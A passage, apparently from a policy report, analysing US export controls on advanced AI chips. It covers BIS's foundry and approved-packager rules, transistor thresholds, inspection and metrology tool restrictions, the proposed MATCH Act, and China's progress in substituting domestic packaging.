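Here $\rho_j$ is the transistor density of the process used for die $j$, and $A_j$ is the die's area. The sum includes every advanced logic die in the package. Silicon interposers without transistors and dies made on older processes with flat transistors add nothing. This method overstates the count because real designs never fill the whole area at maximum density. A company with a borderline chip can instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file, if the customer shares it.

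With round densities close to published estimates for TSMC's processes, the limits allow dies of the following sizes:

| Process | Assumed density per mm² | Largest die below 30 billion | Largest die below 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 200 million | 150 mm² | 200 mm² |

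A single 16-nanometre die can't reach 30 billion transistors, because it would have to be larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor made on a 3-nanometre process is usually small enough to stay under that limit.

Suppose a customer orders a 7-nanometre die of 320 square millimetres and describes it as a processor for cars. The die has 29.1 billion transistors by this method. If an approved packager puts each die in its own package, it can attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry may ship without treating the chip as controlled. If the packager instead puts two of the dies in one package with HBM, the total is 58.2 billion and the chip is still presumed to be controlled. The dies are identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what went into the package can tell the orders apart.

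Under Red Flag 19, a foundry that shipped the bare dies would have had no reason to ask questions, because it would have seen only 29.1 billion transistors and no HBM. The new rule requires the foundry to wait for information from the packager. If the customer sends the dies to a packager that BIS has not approved, the foundry cannot rely on that packager's information.

Transistor count is a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 19 per square millimetre. A 5-nanometre die of 210 square millimetres with the same performance density would have a TPP of about 4,100 and be controlled under 3A090.a, but it would have only 29 billion transistors. A packager could truthfully attest that the chip was below the transistor limit, even with HBM attached. The chip would still legally need a licence, but the foundry might never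 find out.

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is probably right for chips whose designers are not trying to evade the rule. An evader could replace one H100 with about four of the smaller chips, though the additional packages and the connections between them would make this more expensive and less efficient.

### Approved packagers and designers

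BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) names the 24 approved packaging companies.

| Main base | Companies |
|---|---|
| Taiwan (9) | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea (6) | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States (5) | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
| Elsewhere (4) | Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil), KESM (Malaysia), Shinko (Japan) |

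Most of these companies can't package an AI accelerator. Several mainly test chips or add solder bumps to wafers. BIS started from companies already handling advanced logic chips, so the list covers a much broader market than CoWoS.

China's large packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, can't join the approved list because their headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. This also rules out their factories in Singapore, South Korea and Malaysia. But an approved company's factory in China can qualify, because the January 2025 text doesn't require approved packagers to work outside the D:5 countries, as it does foundries that package their own dies. Amkor, for example, has a plant in Shanghai.

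New applicants must agree to keep records and to let US officials inspect their sites. Proposals for international inspections would need the same kind of consent from packagers, and BIS can get it because approval brings in business. But BIS selected the first 24 companies itself, using public and government information, so they did not have to apply. BIS said it would contact them afterwards to check their compliance.

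A separate list names 33 approved designers. It includes all four designers in Epoch AI's estimates (Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, which is listed under its parent, Alphabet), along with Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and defence companies such as Raytheon. A statement from an approved designer rebuts the presumption no matter who packages the chip. King Yuan, a Taiwanese company that tests many of Nvidia's GPUs, is not on the list of approved packagers and doesn't need to be for that work.

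BIS also created a temporary category, "authorised" designers, for those it had not yet vetted. These designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country listed by BIS, have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

### What foundries report

A foundry must file a quarterly report on the 3A090.a chips it sells to authorised designers, including chips it only presumes are in that category. The report lists the designer, product and quantity sold. Reports are due at the end of February, May, August and November, and the first was due on May 31, 2025.

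The foundry also completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. The questions cover whether the company has a website, whether its phone number and address are in different countries, whether it is paying more than the market price, and whether its leading engineers also work for a blacklisted company. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

These reports are of limited use for counting AI chips because foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, and the four largest designers, all approved, use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The original rule also didn't require quarterly reports on Chinese or Singaporean designers that relied on an approved packager, even though BIS considered them riskier than authorised designers.

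The rule also has no equivalent of a material balance, because the packager attests to the number of transistors in each finished product but not to how many dies it received and how many it used. If a foundry sent 100,000 dies to an approved packager and the customer collected 10,000 of them unpackaged, the attestation for the other 90,000 could still be accurate. A requirement to reconcile the two numbers would add little paperwork, since the foundry and the packager both record deliveries.

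BIS estimated that the reports and applications would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work a year, or less than 14 minutes per submission. In that time, a foundry could copy answers from its customer database but could hardly investigate who owned the customer.

### The deadline and the November 2026 changes

BIS had planned to restrict authorised status after April 13, 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to result in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

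After December 31, 2026, a designer keeps authorised status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the day it applied. A company that applies on the last day keeps its status until June 29, 2027. Read literally, the rule gives less time to companies that applied early. One that applied in June 2026 and is still waiting for a decision would lose its status at the start of January.

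A more important change took effect on November 19, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced, among other things, the ways some foreign designers can rebut the presumption. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The change applies to designers that are located or have their ultimate parent in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as well as in China, Russia and other countries on the US lists of concern. In the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries can no longer rebut the presumption for these designers by packaging the chips themselves or using an approved packager. Only the designer's own approval or authorisation counts.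 According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into dies below the transistor limit.

Under the eligibility rules of January 2025, a Singaporean designer can still apply for approval, but a company headquartered in China cannot. If BIS has kept those rules, a Chinese designer now cannot rebut the presumption, even for a small phone or car processor, and its foreign foundry would need a licence for any logic chip at 16 nanometres or below. The rule would then affect a large part of China's ordinary chip design industry, and its relevance to AI would depend on how freely BIS granted licences.

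The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the five added countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. It also covers renting chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for companies based in China and other D:5 countries as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still revise the details.

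### Effects on packagers and their customers

The January 2025 rule gave Chinese designers a strong reason to move their packaging. In February 2025, TrendForce relayed Chinese press reports that TSMC had told customers it would hold back chips at 16 nanometres and below unless an approved company packaged them. A Chinese designer that had used JCET or Tongfu could keep buying from TSMC by sending its dies to ASE or another approved company. Taiwan had the most approved companies, and they were close to TSMC. The reports don't give reliable volumes, so it is unclear how much work moved.

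The move made production easier for the US government to observe, because it brought Chinese designs into plants whose owners had reason to cooperate with BIS and which US officials could in some cases inspect. The November rule removes much of the incentive for the move, because an approved packager's attestation no longer helps a Chinese designer avoid a licence. A designer that can't get a licence will probably try SMIC, China's largest foundry, and a Chinese packager. BIS would then have made advanced chips harder for that designer to obtain, but would know less about the chips the designer did obtain.

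South Korean companies may lose business as well. Samsung runs a foundry and is an approved packager. Smaller designers without approved status, some of them in Southeast Asia, were reportedly the main users of the packaging exemptions. Three of the 24 approved packagers are mainly based in countries that BIS now treats as diversion risks: Fabrinet in Thailand, KESM in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil.

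In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) commented on both the original foundry rule and the December 2024 controls. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip companies, so they include firms on both sides of these transactions. Some stand to gain from the foundry rule because approved status gives them an advantage over smaller competitors.

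The rule's most obvious drawback is its breadth. Manufacturers have made chips with non-flat transistors in volume for more than a decade, and most of these chips have nothing to do with AI. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year. It also delayed the April 2026 deadline by more than eight months, which suggests that vetting designers took longer than it had planned. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, warns that parts of the November rule were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries.

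### Tongfu and AMD's packaging technology

If BIS excludes a Chinese packager from its list, the company still keeps what it has already learned. In 2016, AMD sold an 85% stake in its packaging and testing plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to the company now called Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the deal included a permanent licence open to any customer.

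Under the foundry rule, Tongfu can still package an AMD processor if AMD states that it is below the 3A090.a limits, because AMD is an approved designer. Tongfu has told investors that it handles more than 80% of AMD's packaging and testing orders. Tongfu's own attestation can't help another designer obtain dies from TSMC, because it has no route onto the approved list, even for its work in Malaysia.

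Dies from a Chinese foundry don't need BIS's approval to enter Tongfu's plants, so Tongfu could use the licensed technology to package them for a domestic AI chip designer. But the licence probably matters less for AI accelerators than its unlimited scope suggests. In 2016, AMD's plants mainly packaged processors on ordinary substrates, and AMD later relied on TSMC's CoWoS for its leading accelerators. Tongfu would have gained skilled workers, customers and experience with high-volume production, all of which help, but not a complete process for joining HBM to a large interposer.

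### Testing chips in the United States

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences to export some powerful chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The policy covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualified, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its newer B200 did not.

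An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product and confirm its specifications before export. The exporter also had to show that the sales would not cause a shortage for American customers. China could receive no more than half the volume of a product that the company had shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer needed procedures to prevent unauthorised use.

The testing condition required packages finished in Taiwan to pass through the United States. This let the government collect revenue from the 25% tariff President Trump had imposed on such chips when they entered the country on their way to buyers abroad. It also simplified legal control, because BIS no longer had to rely on the foreign direct product rule once the chips were in the United States.

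The test addresses a different problem from the foundry rule. Few people doubt what an H200 can do, and Nvidia is already an approved designer, so confirming the chip's performance adds little. The laboratory would be more useful for counting chips. If every chip passed through it, the staff could read each one's cryptographic key, compare the total with the licence and give BIS a list of chips that should later appear at the buyer's site, although they could not tell whether the buyer would keep the chips there.

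### Whether the rules have stopped diversion

The clearest success came in October 2024, when TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a teardown of a finished product. The foundry rule did not exist yet, but it would probably have prevented the sales if BIS had introduced it earlier. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and TSMC would have needed an attestation about the finished packages. A packager that reported two large dies beside HBM would have exposed the scheme.

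Huawei's later products provide indirect evidence that the cut-off mattered. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies, along with HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, in several samples of the Ascend 910C. A year after TSMC halted the shipments, Huawei was still using foreign parts, presumably from a stockpile, in one of its best AI processors, which suggests that domestic replacements were scarce or inferior. It also shows that a control achieves little in its first year or two if the buyer already has two million dies.

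It is harder to judge whether the foundry rule has prevented another such case. The quarterly reports go to BIS, so outsiders don't know how many suspicious orders they have revealed, and there is no record of would-be evaders who gave up. In January 2025, BIS called its controls effective but admitted they had "not entirely prevented" diversion. It then closed the packaging routes to designers in more than five countries only 22 months after creating them. Either it had found designers abusing those routes or it thought the risk was too great to wait for proof.

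None of the rules for foundries and packagers could have stopped the server smuggling that prosecutors described in March 2026. The foundry rule makes it harder to have a restricted chip made under a false description, but a smuggler who buys a finished chip doesn't deal with a packager.

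## Restricting exports of inspection and metrology tools

BIS's foundry rules cannot reach a chip that one Chinese company makes and another packages, but governments can try to keep both companies from getting the equipment they need. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted some inspection and metrology tools since October 2022, along with many other kinds of chipmaking equipment. Most of the US limits on wafer inspection tools apply only to named buyers and advanced fabs, and none of the three countries appears to have written a rule specifically for package inspection tools.

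### What the three governments restrict

The first US rule, issued in October 2022, restricted exports mainly according to what the buyer made. A supplier needed a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, including an inspection tool, to a Chinese fab that produced logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rule also required a licence to send certain metal-deposition tools to any Chinese buyer, but that list included no inspection tools.

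Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, one for annealing and one for inspection. The inspection entry covers machines that check EUV masks, which in practice means Lasertec's. Japan left out the electron microscopes that Hitachi High-Tech sells for measuring line widths. The rules don't mention China, but they make licences easier to get for exports to 42 friendly countries and territories, and China isn't among them.

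In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added EUV mask inspection to its own country-wide list. This had little effect on ordinary chipmakers, since no Chinese fab had an EUV scanner. BIS also clarified that a supplier of any inspection tool needs a licence if it knows the tool will be used in Chinese chip production but can't find out whether the chips are advanced.

The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for lithography and deposition equipment in September 2023 and added certain measuring and inspection tools on April 1, 2025. The requirement depends on the destination, so ASML needs a license to send one of these tools to any customer in China, though the government can grant it.

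The most detailed US limits on wafer inspection came in a December 2024 rule that describes the restricted tools by what they can do (Federal Register, 2024).

| US code | Tool | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3B993.q.1 | Inspection of patterned 300 mm wafers | Detects defects of 21 nm or smaller, using light below 400 nm or a high-quality electron beam |
| 3B993.q.2.a | Stand-alone measurement of wafer shape | Improves the alignment of lithography machines |
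| 3B993.q.2.b | Overlay and focus measurement after the resist is developed | Accurate to better than 0.5 nm, and changes wavelength in under 25 milliseconds |
| 3B994.q.3 | Optical measurement of three-dimensional structures | Works out the shape of a pattern with advanced software |

BIS did not require licences for all sales of inspection and metrology tools to China because fabs also use them to make older chips. Suppliers need a licence if the buyer makes advanced chips or is on the Entity List. For listed buyers marked "Footnote 5," the rule also covers tools made outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts 16 of these buyers. BIS presumes that any foreign tool containing a chip depends on US technology, so the rule covers almost every modern inspection system sold to them.

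However, BIS exempted most exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other allies that can impose their own controls. Hitachi can therefore sell a microscope to a fab that KLA can't supply, if Japan allows it. The exemption doesn't cover exports from Singapore or Israel, where KLA has plants. According to CSIS, KLA's chief executive pointed to those plants on an earnings call in 2020, when an earlier US rule covered only tools made in the United States.

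The next table separates controls on the whole of China from those on particular buyers.

| Tool | All of China | Named buyers or advanced fabs only |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Netherlands, United States | |
| Newest immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands, Japan, United States | |
| Older immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands, since September 2024 | United States |
| EUV mask inspection | Japan, United States | |
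| Wafer inspection and metrology | Netherlands, for certain tools | United States |
| Package inspection | | United States, for some tools |

### Why EUV was easier to control

China has never received an EUV machine. According to CSIS, the US government persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel ASML's licence to send one to SMIC. The Netherlands could do this without a new law because EUV machines were already on an international list of sensitive goods that it had agreed to license.

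In September 2023, four years after the EUV decision, the Netherlands restricted the newest immersion DUV machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. Two months later, the United States extended its authority to older models bound for advanced Chinese fabs, even if they contained only a trace of American content. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those older models in September 2024.

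Chinese fabs had already learned to make advanced chips with them. The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ depends on the process. With $k_1$ at 0.28, an immersion DUV machine (193 nm, $NA$ 1.35) can print features of about 40 nm and an EUV machine (13.5 nm, $NA$ 0.33) about 11 nm. To get from 40 nm to 20 nm with DUV, a fab can print half of the lines, then print the other half in between. SMIC used repeated patterning of this kind to make the 7-nanometre-class processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023.

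The second set of lines has to be placed accurately. If lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide, an error of 2.4 nm narrows a gap by 12%, and an error of 1.5 nm narrows it by 7.5%. BIS puts immersion machines accurate to 1.5 nm or better on the country-wide list and applies narrower limits to those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Overlay metrology matters more to a fab without EUV because it has more exposures to align, which is the reason BIS gives for restricting overlay tools.

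EUV exports to China were easier to block than DUV exports because China had no EUV machines, no Chinese fab needed them for ordinary chips, and ASML had little Chinese EUV business to lose. DUV machines were already in daily use across China, including in fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. Having one supplier does not explain the difference, since ASML also makes nearly all immersion DUV machines, with Nikon of Japan far behind.

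Inspection tools are closer to DUV in all these respects, and their suppliers are in more countries. Only one government had to act to control EUV. Among allies, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), controls work only if everyone acts together, and no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

### KLA's withdrawal in October 2022

BIS released the first US rule on Friday, October 7, 2022, and Reuters reported that KLA would stop some sales and services to advanced fabs in China from the following Tuesday night. The cut-off covered the same types of logic, DRAM and flash memory chips as the rule. Engineers from KLA and other American toolmakers also reportedly stopped supporting equipment at YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory.

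The withdrawal also affected a company from South Korea, a US ally. KLA's notice covered SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi until BIS gave SK Hynix a one-year authorisation a few days later. Samsung and TSMC received similar permissions for their Chinese fabs. BIS later made Samsung's and SK Hynix's permissions open-ended, but removed them from the end of 2025, so the two companies now depend on licences again.

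Losing KLA's help did not stop advanced production in China. The Huawei phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processor went on sale ten months later. Ten months is too soon to judge the long-term effect, because SMIC already had the tools and the process, and probably had spare parts in stock. CSIS concludes that US controls set back Chinese flash memory, though it does not separate the effect of KLA's withdrawal from that of losing other suppliers.

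KLA also expected losses, estimating in late October 2022 that the rule would reduce its 2023 revenue by $600–900 million. Instead, its sales to China rose from about $2.8 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2023 to about $4.2 billion the following year, while its sales elsewhere fell. Older fabs, which were expanding fast, could still legally buy KLA's tools. The December 2024 rule probably had more effect. KLA expected it to cost about $500 million in 2025, and China's share of its revenue has since fallen well below the 2024 peak.

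### What Chinese fabs bought before each deadline

Buyers often had months of warning before export controls took effect. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. The Dutch government let ASML ship some of the newest immersion machines under existing licences until the end of the year. Bloomberg, citing customs data, reported that China's imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion in December 2023, nearly eleven times as much as a year earlier.

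China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, then to 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. Some of these sales filled Chinese orders that ASML had been unable to deliver during the earlier chip shortage. China accounted for about 30% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive.

SEMI estimates that China's total spending on chipmaking equipment also grew, from $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation for the toolmakers' strong Chinese sales, and quotes a Lam Research executive who said customers were building up inventory. These totals don't separate inspection tools from the rest, and much of the growth would have happened anyway, because China was building fabs for older chips.

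KLA's lead times should make its tools harder to stockpile at short notice than spare parts. If a system takes a year to deliver and a government announces a rule six months before it takes effect, a fab that orders after the announcement will usually be too late. Fabs can avoid this by ordering before the announcement, and since 2022 they have had good reason to expect a new US rule about once a year.

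### Service, spare parts and software

KLA's tools have a median life of 24 years, so a fab that retired them at a steady rate would lose only about 3% of them a year (1 − 0.5^(1/24)). A ban on new tools would therefore stop the fab from expanding long before it reduced existing production. Cutting off service could reduce production much sooner.

US companies already need a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of deposition and etching tools, still service tools there. Both keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and deal with faults. Some experts think that without this help, advanced Chinese fabs would lose the use of these machines within a year.

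ChinaTalk is more sceptical. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and many are subcontractors, so a fab could hire them after the foreign company left. Parts would be harder to find. A DUV scanner needs a laser light source that wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply the light sources instead, and unauthorised copies of many other parts are common.

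The effect would also vary by tool, since a fab can keep running without some of its inspection systems but not without its scanners. Losing accurate measurements causes problems more slowly. An overlay tool that drifts by a nanometre still produces readings, and the fab may use them to adjust a scanner in the wrong direction. Engineers can check for drift with reference wafers, but they need the vendor's software and calibration data to correct some errors.

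Software matters more for inspection than for most chipmaking equipment, because algorithms have to pick out the harmful defects. When a fab introduces a new process, the old settings may miss new kinds of defect or flag thousands of harmless ones. Without updates, even a mechanically sound tool becomes less useful with each new process, although a fab that keeps making the same chip would be little affected.

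The December 2024 rule is meant to stop restricted tools from being serviced through intermediaries. BIS told suppliers to be suspicious if they don't know whether a tool had a licence when it entered China, if a third party has upgraded it for more advanced work, or if a new customer wants support designed for a company now on the Entity List. The rule also requires a licence for listed parts that Chinese toolmakers would use to develop or make inspection equipment like that in the 3B993 and 3B994 entries. This requirement could affect China's output for longer than a limit on finished tools would, because it slows the development of replacements.

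### The case for country-wide limits

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in October 2025 that controls on particular buyers had failed. Its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the companies' combined sales. The committee recommended country-wide limits and closer alignment with allies. The $38 billion includes legal sales to ordinary chipmakers, so it reflects China's dependence on foreign tools but doesn't measure how many went into advanced fabs.

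Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports a bill to impose such limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). A main concern is that companies can buy tools for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one. An inspection tool that finds 21 nm defects works just as well after the move, and the vendor may not learn that it was moved. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) also argues that China easily gets around lists of named companies by using front companies.

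BIS's own rules suggest that these concerns are reasonable. In December 2024, it warned suppliers about factories that make older chips in one building and advanced chips in a physically connected one. A supplier must now treat both buildings as advanced unless it can show otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that CXMT, which leads China's efforts to make HBM, was not on the Entity List as of September 2025 and could still buy American equipment. It also reports that CXMT had recalculated its chips' features to fall below the October 2022 limits.

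Country-wide limits are simpler to enforce than limits that require proof of what a fab makes, because customs officers can check a tool's model number but not a fab's production process.

### The case against them

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on its October 2022 rule. Many of the companies that commented agreed with the rule's aims but said unilateral U.S. controls would encourage customers to avoid American products. Some also said buyers could get the same tools from other countries. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch made a similar case in their industry-funded work for CSIS.

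Toolmakers also say that Chinese sales pay for research. KLA spends about 11% of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, losing all of its roughly $4 billion in annual Chinese sales would cut research spending by about $440 million. But KLA could spend a larger share of its revenue on research, and demand from AI chipmakers is replacing some of the lost sales.

CSIS's Gregory Allen doubts that holding back on export controls would change China's plans. By 2015, before the recent controls, China had set targets for replacing foreign equipment. YMTC started a campaign to remove American suppliers in 2019, when no major US control applied to the company. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign. Allen concludes that half measures have most of the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

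Even if China would seek independence without export controls, the controls could help it succeed. A Chinese inspection company needs fabs that will try its early, unreliable products, and fabs have little commercial reason to do so while KLA's tools are available. A country-wide ban would give Chinese toolmakers every fab in the country as a customer, including hundreds of production lines for older chips where weaker tools may be good enough. This would matter only if the ban lasted until those companies became competitive, and they would also have to manage without foreign parts.

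China could retaliate as well. It has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets during its disputes with the United States.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would shift export controls from named buyers towards country-wide limits. The bill would require officials to identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days. The April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines this as equipment that no company from China or another adversary country makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Exporters would need a licence to send this equipment anywhere in China, and officials would normally refuse one.

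The minimum list of equipment that officials must include under the text covers EUV mask inspection and immersion DUV scanners. It includes the scanners regardless of how accurately they align, which would bring in models that current US rules treat less strictly. The list omits the wafer inspection and metrology tools that BIS described in 2024, but officials could add them after the review, and KLA's best optical systems would probably meet the definition. A June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) compares Chinese equipment with products sold by the United States and its allies instead of the market leader's. Depending on how officials read it, a tool might then escape control if China matched only a weaker allied product.

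A second set of limits would apply to advanced Chinese fabs, restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Allies would have to stop supplying nearly all equipment to them and require licences for service, which the bill defines to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. These limits would affect metrology most, because they would cover Hitachi's microscopes and ASML's overlay tools even if neither was on the country-wide list.

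If allies did not adopt matching controls, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies. The House text from April gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) and other recent reports put the limit at 150 days. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 with the 150-day limit, late August with the 240-day limit, or late October with the extension. Chinese fabs would have at least five months to stockpile parts. The House text makes any extension depend on steps to prevent such stockpiling.

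The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi. It would expire after five years.

Members introduced the bill on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Its inclusion made the MATCH Act much more likely to pass, and the Dutch government began trying to have it removed.

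The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise," according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Both outlets are Chinese state media with an interest in stressing disagreement among US allies, but the Dutch government has objected publicly since at least June.

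Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said in early December that the bill was too broad and might drop out of the defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If Congress can't amend it in time, it will probably return in 2027. A delay would give Chinese buyers more warning.

### Package inspection and ordinary chipmaking

Tools for inspecting packages fall mostly outside these rules. The main US entry for inspection covers tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers. Microbumps are tens of micrometres apart, so a tool can find a missing or misshapen one with a resolution far coarser than 21 nm. The Congressional Research Service says BIS added China-wide controls on advanced packaging equipment in December 2024, but these concern processing steps. The same rule restricts software for designing multi-die packages.

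An older and broader US entry, 3B992, covers general equipment for inspecting and testing electronic parts, including some package inspection systems. Suppliers need a licence to send these tools to a Footnote 5 company. But BIS chose those companies for their role in making advanced chips, and its separate limits on advanced fabs exclude packaging steps that do not change a chip's technology level. Camtek, Onto and KLA can therefore still sell most package inspection tools to China's large packaging companies, unless another rule applies to the buyer.

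BIS could add an entry for tools that inspect or measure fine-pitch microbumps. It would have to decide how fine the pitch must be, because phone and networking chips use similar connections. A rule that named HBM would be more precise, but the supplier would have to know what the customer planned to package.

A country-wide limit on wafer inspection would affect many more companies. Most of KLA's recent Chinese demand comes from fabs making older chips. How much they would lose depends partly on the size of the chips. The yield formula from the section on security chiplets, $Y = e^{-AD}$, gives these results if poorer inspection doubled the number of defects:

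| Die | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small microcontroller | 0.1 cm² | 99% | 98% |
| Full-size AI processor | 8 cm² | 45% | 20% |

The microcontroller maker would lose about 1% of its good chips, while the AI chipmaker would lose more than half. The actual gap would be smaller, because designers can still sell some partly defective processors. Less effective inspection would still reduce the yield of AI chips far more than that of small, ordinary ones.

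Ordinary fabs inspect wafers to make chips reliable as well as to improve yield. Carmakers need chips that work for many years, and a chip with a small defect can pass the final test and fail later in a vehicle. A new fab also needs good inspection tools to get its process working. A ban would therefore harm new fabs more than established ones, and some of the harm would reach foreign companies that buy Chinese chips.

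BIS has already tried a less drastic arrangement for one listed Chinese fab. Since December 2024, it has let suppliers send the fab certain older equipment without an individual licence. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the fab is not using the equipment to make advanced chips. BIS excluded the inspection and metrology tools in its 3B993 and 3B994 entries from this arrangement. If BIS extended the same conditions to those tools in ordinary fabs, it would learn where the tools were and what they were inspecting, which it would not learn from a ban.

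## Checking how fast China can replace foreign packaging and tools

Restrictions on tools, memory and packaging work only while Chinese companies lack substitutes. Those companies already package AI accelerators in volume. They make a small amount of HBM, supply between an eighth and a quarter of the inspection and metrology tools China buys, and have no EUV machine in production.

### Chinese packaging plants

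SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, runs the closest Chinese equivalent to TSMC's CoWoS lines. SMIC founded the company in 2014 with JCET, China's largest packager. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, which many saw as an attempt to protect SJ from US restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

SJ earned about 85% of China's 2024 revenue from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a summary of the company's share prospectus. That share alone puts the HHI at 7,225 or more, so 2.5D packaging is about as concentrated inside China as outside it. SJ had about 8% of the world market, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026).

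SJ moved from trials to volume production in about two years. Its multi-die packaging brought in RMB 86 million in 2022, RMB 745 million in 2023 and RMB 2.08 billion in 2024. The company had already spent years adding bumps to wafers and testing them, so a complete newcomer would probably need longer.

The next table compares SJ Semiconductor's processes, as listed in its *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), with TSMC's. Sizes are multiples of the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

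| Type of interposer | SJ in mid-2026 | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Single piece of silicon | Large-scale production, up to about 3 times | CoWoS-S, up to 3.3 times |
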